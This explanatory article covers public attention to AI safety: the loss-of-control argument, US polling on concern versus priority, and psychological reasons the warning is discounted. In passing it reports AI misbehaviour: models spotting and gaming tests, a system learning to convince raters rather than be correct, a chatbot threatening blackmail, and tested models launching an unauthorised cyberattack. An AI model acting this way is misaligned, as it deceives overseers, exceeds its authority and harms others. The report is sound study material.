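# Public attention to AI safety: communication, media and the number of researchers

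## What AI safety researchers want the public to know

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very advanced ones, from causing serious harm. Many of its researchers have long said that too few people outside the field hear or understand their main warning, that people could lose control of very advanced systems. They also say this keeps the field small.

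The complaint that the public ignores warnings about AI could mean several things. Most people may never have heard the warnings, they may have heard them but not believe them, or they may believe them but care more about immediate concerns such as paying the rent. Each possibility needs its own evidence and calls for a different remedy.

### The core warning

AI safety researchers argue that developers train AI systems rather than write them line by line, and cannot yet reliably check what aims a trained system has. They add that companies and their customers are letting more capable systems act with less supervision. Some researchers conclude that people could one day be unable to correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes, and some of them think this could lead to human extinction.

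Hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. In a conventional program, a programmer who finds a fault can look for the line of code that causes it. The systems behind chatbots have no such lines because each is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts those strengths, called weights, when the network gets something wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, that developers can neither fully predict nor fully control the resulting behaviour.

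Saying that a system has an "aim" here means that its actions tend towards some result, whether or not it is conscious. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. They had wanted an agent that fetches coins but had trained one that goes to a location, and no test could have revealed the difference while the coin stayed in the same place. In another experiment, people gave a system feedback on its answers, and it became better at convincing them that its answers were correct without giving more correct answers.

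Testing before release does not reliably catch such errors. Bengio and colleagues report that models now often distinguish a test from real use, and that they find loopholes in the tests themselves. A system that passes may therefore be safe, or may only have behaved well while being tested. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers do not yet have a reliable way to give a system the aims they intend, and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

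Human supervision of AI agents is shrinking because customers pay for unsupervised work. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human involvement, for example by writing files, running code or acting on websites. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of task agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As agents complete longer tasks alone, people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage, and competition discourages companies from adding checks that take time.

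Bengio and colleagues argue that people would completely lose control of an AI system only if three conditions held at once: the system could get round its overseers, it tended to use that ability, and somebody had deployed it where it had the access to do harm. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities and had shown only rudimentary forms of them in laboratories. Events in 2026 make that judgement look partly out of date. According to Nolan, models being tested internally at Anthropic and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took actions in the outside world that nobody had authorised, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated, which they could not have done if they had lost control.

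Losing control of an AI system would hurt the people who built it along with everyone else, so building it before a rival does gives no protection. This makes the warning about losing control different from an ordinary argument about an arms race.

### Three terms, and the harms they leave out

The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies the term to any risk of the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second category includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches its full technological powers in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches them successfully and then ruins its prospects. Surveys of AI researchers are similarly broad when they ask about extinction or an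 equally permanent "disempowerment" of the human species.

Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why such risks might deserve their own category. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the first leaves survivors who can rebuild and have descendants.

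*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for severe cases, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. A system can be misaligned without threatening anyone's control, as when an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and expose them. A person could also deliberately instruct a system to escape control, and the system would then be doing what its user intended. A loss of control could be a disaster without being an existential one.

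Most of what newspapers report about AI harm falls outside these terms. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use, a person deliberately does harm with the help of AI, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control. Job losses count as a systemic risk because they can follow from systems that work as intended. The 2025 edition of the assessment covered bias, the unfair treatment of some groups of people, but the 2026 edition left this present-day harm to others.

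The evidence also differs. Investigators can document fraud victims and faked images. For loss of control, researchers rely on laboratory studies, modelling, theory and early incidents that fell short of actual loss of control, so communicators who warn of it are asking people to worry about something that has never happened. Some critics suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) tried to pre-empt that objection by calling it crucial to address the damage AI already does, and argued that governments could prepare for both kinds of risk.

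### When the warning reached a wide public

The worry is older than the technology. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founders of computing and its neighbouring fields, raised versions of it in the middle of the twentieth century. It reached large audiences much later:

- **2014:** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the difficulty of controlling machines far more capable than people, and it appeared on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books.
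- **May 2023:** Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- **September 2025:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a best-seller.
- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 170 million views within days, by the count in Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

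### Awareness, concern and salience

A view count measures how often a message was shown, but not how it affected the people who saw it. It could have changed their awareness, concern or salience, which are distinct. *Awareness* is having heard of a risk or an argument. *Concern* is saying, when asked, that one is worried about it. *Salience* is how high the issue ranks among everything a person cares about, which shows when people name it unprompted or vote on it.

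People can be aware of a risk and sincerely concerned about it even when it has low salience for them. For example, a tenant in an old house has read that old wiring can start fires, and when a neighbour asks whether the wiring worries her, she truthfully says yes. But when her landlord offers to fix one thing before winter, she asks for a new boiler.

In one small survey, people who had heard more about the argument for AI existential risk were not reliably more concerned about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk about the 2025 book. The survey asked how much people had previously heard of the argument, how probable they thought an existential catastrophe was if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Of the 89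 people who answered both before and after the talk, only one had heard nothing of the argument. Before the talk, those who had heard a great deal did not give reliably higher estimates of the probability than those who had heard a little. Soares gave the talk himself, and the audience was not a representative sample of the public, so the result is weak evidence about people who weren't there.

Before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 national poll that Kestin and Soares cite for comparison, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement. These figures measure concern rather than salience, because a respondent who agrees about AI can also agree about pandemics, housing and crime. To measure salience, a pollster has to make people choose between issues or ask an open-ended question.

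### From an argument to a new researcher

The researchers' complaint assumes a sequence: somebody makes the argument, news organisations report it, members of the public become concerned, their concern becomes a political priority, and some of the people who have heard about the subject start working on it themselves.

People can drop out at each step. An editor may run a story about jobs instead of the argument. Some readers dismiss the idea as science fiction after seeing the headline. Others find it convincing and tell a pollster so, but vote based on prices. Even a voter who puts AI first may be unable to move into research because they lack the training, can't find an opening, or couldn't pay their mortgage on the salary.

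These losses multiply. If, for illustration, one person in ten got through each of four transitions, one in ten thousand would reach the end. Doubling the initial audience would double the number of new researchers, but so would doubling the share who get through any one of the later steps. A publicity campaign makes sense if the heaviest losses come early, but if they come late, the same money might do more if spent on salaries.

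People do not always follow this sequence. A student may read one book and apply for a post without being influenced by newspapers or elections. People who are convinced of the risks may also build AI instead of researching its safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement while running companies that build the technology, which Klainerman calls a paradox. Nolan reports that Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said the company's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there ..." because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

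### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Whether the warning gets too little attention depends partly on whether it is true, and informed people disagree about that. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Kauk (2026), who put the survey question to 241 AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the estimates of specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, differ roughly tenfold. All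 these numbers are judgements made without a record of past cases, and they are most useful for showing how much the people who made them disagree.

Much of the disagreement among experts is about what future AI systems will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided on whether this is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be.

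Klainerman, a mathematician, is among those who doubt that AI will enter runaway self-improvement. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics. But he argues that existing systems improve particular components towards objectives that people supply, and that nobody has explained how this would become a process that sustains itself and invents new concepts. He compares the problem to building a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where chemists can make many of the parts but cannot get them to keep one another going. The comparison shows that such a step can be very hard, but not that AI developers will meet the same obstacle. Klainerman's argument applies mainly to the fastest and most extreme scenarios, because the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out for a loss of control do not include runaway self-improvement.

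People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about how much attention it warrants. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. This calculation assumes that a life is equally valuable whenever it is lived, a simplification that Bostrom adopts and many people reject. A 5% chance of extinction would be a grave matter even if only people alive today counted, but at far lower probabilities the case for attention depends mostly on this assumption.

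AI experts also worry about other risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6%. The question covered harm between 2025 and 2030, which favours dangers that are already visible. Still, an expert who ranks disinformation or the concentration of power above loss of control has no reason to want the public to rank them differently. Klainerman goes further and thinks it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He fears that the attention such predictions received in September 2026 could start a moralising movement that demands a complete halt to AI research.

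## Many people are worried, but few put AI first

In September 2026 nearly three-quarters of American adults told one pollster that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. When another pollster asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem, about one in a hundred mentioned computers or technology of any kind. A lack of stated concern therefore does not explain why AI is low on the US political agenda.

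### How many people are worried

The higher figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. Asked about the prospect that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The question doesn't specify how AI might do this. Someone who pictures a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help counts as concerned, and so does someone who pictures a system that nobody can switch off. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Loss of control, the researchers' main warning, is therefore the larger fear for only a third of the public. The rest may still worry about it. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),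 a CBS News poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Two other polls asked how likely AI was to end humanity. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

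Fewer people agree as the claim about AI risk gets stronger. While 73% are at least somewhat concerned and 63% see at least a moderate risk, 37% see a significant risk or worse, 27% think extinction is likely and 17% think it is nearly certain. These figures are only roughly comparable because the samples and wordings differ. National polls support both a campaigner's claim that most Americans worry about extinction and a sceptic's claim that most do not expect it. Someone who puts the chance at 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, could sensibly tell one pollster that she is concerned and another that extinction is unlikely.

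Much of this concern predates Jacob Coxon's resignation and the other warnings of September 2026. In July 2023, 70% of voters called AI extinction risk a global priority. General opinion of AI worsened later. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Quinnipiac's September figure was 53%, so opinion changed little over six months of further news, including the resignation.

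Opinion about the speed of development has been similarly steady. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in May. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64% from an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Differences in method could easily explain gaps of this size. But none of these trend questions mentions survival, so fear of extinction may have grown in September without affecting the answers.

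Britons share Americans' worry. After a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was rising.

### How many put AI first

The share of people who name AI as a priority depends heavily on how many issues they may pick. From 8 to 12 October 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important for their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These percentages add up to 337, so the average respondent included more than three of the five issues, and respondents could include AI without leaving out the cost of living.

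In April, the news outlet Puck (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list. Only 1% chose AI first, and 3% chose it first or second. By July, these figures had risen to 2% and 4%, while 45% put the cost of living first or second.

Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, then sorts the answers into categories. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category "advancement of computers/technology" drew 1% in August and September 2026, after less than 0.5% in each of the three months before. Gallup (2024) also recorded 1% in April 2024. In a poll of a thousand people, 1% is ten people, so these small changes mean little. But even after two and a half years of news about AI, few people name it unprompted.

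| What respondents could choose | Poll | AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several issues | AP-NORC, October 2026, reported by EconoTimes | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Two issues from a list | Puck, July 2026 | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| One issue from a list | Puck, July 2026 | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Any problem, in their own words | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% | Government and poor leadership, 30% |

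Gallup's category is an imperfect measure of the priority people give AI. It covers every kind of technology, which inflates the figure, but staff may file an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, which could lower it. A low score also does not mean that politicians ignore an issue. In September 2026 the environment and climate change also drew 1%, and guns drew less than 0.5%, yet both are regular issues in American election campaigns.

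AI does not rank high whether people can name several issues or only one. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) let adults list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year, and AI did not make the top ten. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). 29% gave an economic answer, and AI was not among the topics that reached 4%.

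AI did not become a leading issue late in the midterm campaign. In October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*, 2026), which left around three in ten for all other issues combined.

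Gallup also asked its open question in 107 countries between March and October 2025, with about 1,000 respondents in each, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. The United States was unusual in putting politics first, but as was common elsewhere, technology was not among its leading answers.

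Jain's poll shows the gap most clearly because it measured belief and priority in the same people. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, while only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% held the first view without the second, only about 2% of all voters did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who expected extinction and roughly 5% of the rest, a difference that rounding alone could explain. In this sample, people who believed that AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. Most of those who ranked it in their top two did not expect extinction, and may have been thinking of jobs, children or data centres.

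### Why the two kinds of answer differ

A question about a named risk brings that risk to mind, and respondents can easily agree that it is worrying. A September 2025 poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), is an extreme example. It asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years, and gave developing nuclear or biological weapons and blackmailing users as examples. To answer no, respondents had to reject the mere possibility. Even so, only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. People do not agree with everything a pollster suggests, and it would be wrong to dismiss the September results as products of their wording.

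Questions about priorities can be just as easy to agree with. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Respondents could support both aims without giving anything up.

When people must choose between concerns, AI competes with problems they already feel, such as high prices, while loss of control over AI is still a prediction. In a survey that PBS News (2026) reported in late October, 47% of Americans said rising prices were causing them real pain. In October, during the eighth month of the war with Iran, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the war was extremely important to their vote. In Ipsos' *Americans' economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026), 54% of registered voters mentioned the economy and high prices when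 describing what was influencing their vote, and 20% mentioned Iran, Israel or foreign policy.

Voters also have trouble telling the parties apart on AI. In Pew's July survey, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% agreed with the Republicans and 51% agreed with neither. Of the twelve subjects Pew covered, the budget deficit had the next highest share for "neither", at 33%. Voters who care about AI may not know which party to support, unlike those who care about abortion. Concern is also fairly even across party lines. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

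Other pollsters found the parties less alike, partly because they asked differently. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Almost all respondents chose a party, so they must include many who would have declined to choose in Pew's survey. By late September, however, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found independents siding with the Democrats on AI. If that lasts, the lack of a party difference will explain less of AI's low salience at the next election than at this one.

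People who are worried about AI may also be unsure what to ask anyone to do about it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania offered only the federal government and the states as choices, and 52% wanted the federal government to lead. Most Americans in a CBS News poll also doubted that government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately.

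Data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems, are an exception. A resident who dislikes a proposed data centre can attend a planning meeting or vote against the councillor who approved it. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, nearly the share who included AI in AP-NORC's looser question. Some of these voters may care about electricity bills and know nothing about alignment, so their opposition is poor evidence of support for AI safety. But it does suggest that an AI issue can become more important to voters when it involves a specific place and decision.

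All these explanations fit the polls, but no poll here separates their effects. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample different versions of the question. The AP-NORC and Gallup polls also differ in method and population, although these differences could hardly account for the whole gap between 35% and 1%.

### Whether people can hold only so much worry

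A common explanation for the gap is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry reduces their existing ones. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry. If it is right, AI safety communicators are competing with worries such as the price of petrol, and every success they have reduces concern for some other cause.

Answers to Gallup's open question over many years seem to support the idea. On 7 September 2001, 39% of respondents named an economic problem. By 11 October, a month after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the share had fallen to 20%, although the country was in a recession. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic closed businesses and put millions out of work, yet only 13% of respondents named an economic problem at the start of April and 9% at the start of July. In both cases, many people appear to have named a new threat instead of the economy.

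However, these figures measure salience, meaning what people mention first. Someone who answered "terrorism" in October 2001 may have been as worried about her job as she was in August. Gallup's percentages for September 2026 add up to 133, so respondents named an average of about one and a third problems. With so few answers each, a new problem has to displace an old one from the results even if no one has become less worried about the old one.

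Surveys in which people rate each worry separately give the idea less support. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which Republicans' average level of concern across all the listed issues was 30%, down from 53% in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency. Democrats' average was 51%. If each person had a fixed stock of worry, a fall in one concern should have raised others and kept the average roughly level. The hypothesis could still hold if the pool has a maximum size and need not always be full, but then Republicans, at least, have room for more worry about AI. Some respondents may also have really been expressing approval or disapproval of the president.

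Worries about AI and prices have grown at the same time. The share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, and 47% reported real pain from prices in October, up sharply from previous years. A strict limit on worry would have made it hard for both to increase. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither survey followed the same people over time to see how a new worry affected their old ones.

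On balance, the polls suggest that people prioritize only a limited number of issues, but there is little sign of a limit on how many they can worry about. Communicators can therefore probably raise concern about AI without reducing concern about other issues, but Jain's figures suggest that this would do little to raise AI's rank among people's priorities.

### What support for rules tells a legislator

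Support for regulation is even broader than concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. A legislator can reasonably infer that few voters would object to such a requirement in principle.

The support also persists when pollsters mention some counterarguments. Quinnipiac's question mentioned one drawback, slower development. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Some optimists also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI's effects to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected very positive effects.

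The 86% figure is much weaker evidence about which law to pass. The question does not specify who would write the standards, what a system would have to demonstrate, or what would happen to a company whose system failed, so respondents may have had in mind anything from a voluntary certificate to a licensing agency that could block a release. Support for a halt shows how much such details can matter. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the *Politico* poll, which offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. A legislator who relied on the second result might overestimate how many voters would choose a pause if they could also choose a slowdown.

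The figure also can't show how many people would base their vote on the issue. Quinnipiac found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, which is closer to a voting decision, but real candidates also have positions on prices, immigration and the war. In a district with 100,000 voters, the national figures would imply about 86,000 supporters of independent standards and, based on Puck's July result, about 2,000 people who consider AI the country's biggest issue. With 86,000 supporters, it is safe to vote for a bill, but a committee chair who lets the bill expire faces little pressure from them because most will choose their representative for other reasons. The 2,000 could decide a very close race, but only if they wanted the same thing and could tell which candidate offered it.

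Congressional staff also appear to think that few voters put AI first. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of these staffers, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked AI and data centres.

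## Why the argument is hard to understand and easy to put aside

Voters who expect AI to end humanity but still put prices first may simply feel the effects of prices more. Some campaigners think human psychology also makes the warning hard to take in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They take these ideas from research on other subjects. Extinction was the least persuasive of six themes in their own message test, but the test compared people's preferences and cannot show what caused them.

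### Thoughts of death

The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of dying by clinging to their culture's values and their self-esteem. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend the beliefs they already hold. If so, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then lead most of them to dismiss the book's argument.

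*Reminders of Mortality* describes the founding experiments, in which participants wrote about what would happen to them physically as they died and about the emotions that the thought aroused. The experimenters expected this to make participants more willing to praise people who upheld cultural values and to punish people who violated them.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing such effects. In a 2001 experiment, people rated an essay on how humans differ from animals more warmly if they had first answered questions about death rather than about another unpleasant situation. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated the experiment with 128 volunteers and found no evidence of a difference. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports a set of failed replications.

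*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on whether a reminder of death strengthens the influence of whichever social norm people have in mind. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. But researchers are more likely to publish positive results than disappointing ones, and correcting for this gave estimates ranging from −0.36 to 0.15.

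Even if the effect is real, it might not apply to warnings about AI. The theory predicts it only after people have been distracted from conscious thoughts of death, and an audience at a talk about extinction is thinking about death throughout. At the Harvard talk on the 2025 book, Kestin and Soares found that nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the argument raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. People who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually willing to think about death, so this is only weak evidence against avoidance.

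### Growth that keeps doubling

People tend to extend a trend in a straight line, even when the growth is exponential. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen exponentially and asked them to predict its later value. Most guesses were far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later research in which highly educated people made the same mistake, even when they knew about the bias.

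Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After the first six months, an observer sees that it has grown by 1 and expects the same growth every half-year, so she predicts that it will reach 1 + 6 = 7 after three years. The true figure is 2⁶ = 64, about nine times her prediction. If she revises her forecast after a year, when the quantity is 4 and has just grown by 2, she predicts 4 + (4 × 2) = 12, which is still less than a fifth of the true figure.

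*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI's capabilities as doubling every seven months and suggests that people may be making this mistake about AI, but it doesn't test the idea. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. Straight-line thinking could explain that error, but so could misjudging how hard the problems were.

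People can also understand exponential growth and still doubt that AI will follow it, and explaining compound growth to them would not answer their objections. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the data behind one well-known claim of exponential growth, and concluded in February 2026 that growth had already begun to slow. AI systems have kept improving quickly since then, which counts against that conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes an AI expert who objects more generally that anyone who extended the historical shrinking of transistors far enough would predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

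### Dangers outside anyone's experience

In a 1977 study by the psychologist Timothy Rogers and his colleagues, people remembered an adjective better if they had considered whether it described them than if they had considered what it meant. This self-reference effect concerns memory, but Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to interest and action. They argue that nobody has lived through anything like a takeover by machines, while any parent can imagine a child growing too attached to a chatbot.

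Their evidence about AI comes from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement and the international summit that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. The timing fits the theory, but a shocking story can also attract readers who don't relate it to their own lives.

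Raine's death was also a real event, and people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. In a 1973 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. Psychologists call this way of judging the availability heuristic, and it makes loss of control seem less likely because there is no past case to recall.

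The 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion about nuclear weapons although no full nuclear war had taken place. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is not a counterexample, because audiences knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of them remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. AI has no such pictures, and its most serious incidents so far, such as the 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, left little to photograph.

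The size of the threatened loss may not help either, because people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and respond to that picture. If they respond to human deaths the same way, a warning about eight billion deaths may move them little more than one about a few thousand.

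Parfit's guess that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad was also roughly right. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested it in 2019 and found that many people changed their answer once they considered the long-term consequences. The study was not about AI, and nobody seems to have tested whether the number of victims in an AI warning matters.

### What people say when they reject the warning

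In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning and asked whether they agreed with it and why. Its researchers then sorted the answers of the 342 people who disagreed by the reasons they gave. An answer could count under more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
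| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The statement itself probably prompted the most common answer. Many people objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others named problems it leaves out, especially climate change. In the younger half of the sample, 43.3% gave this kind of answer, compared with 27.8% in the older half. Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still favour strict rules for AI companies, so these respondents do not all oppose AI safety.

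Many of those who answered "not yet" treated it as a complete argument and didn't say why there would be time to act later. Someone who underestimates exponential growth might answer like that, but so might someone who has thought about it and expects slow progress. The survey can't show whether people are avoiding the thought of death, since hardly anyone would give that as a reason. People often don't know why they believe something, and may invent a reason when a researcher asks for one.

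Developers train AI systems, so it is wrong to say that an AI can do only what people have programmed it to do, as some of those who trusted in human control wrote. The mistake is common. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of American adults have heard at least a little about AI. Far fewer know how it works. In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults, analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 39% correctly answered that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules. Only 28% knew that a chatbot answers a question by predicting which words should come next, while 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better on this question, at 27%.

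A person who believes that programmers wrote an AI system's rules can reasonably expect the programmers to fix any bad ones. Learning that the system instead guesses the next word might not worry her, because that sounds harmless too. To see the danger, she would also have to learn that developers now build agents from such systems and let them act on their own.

### Words that mean different things

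AI safety's vocabulary makes the argument harder to understand. A motorist knows "alignment" as an adjustment to a car's wheels. Researchers also disagree about whose wishes an aligned AI system should follow. Field defines alignment as the pursuit of human values and interests, which would exclude a system that faithfully helps a fraudster, whereas a definition based on the user's intentions would include it.

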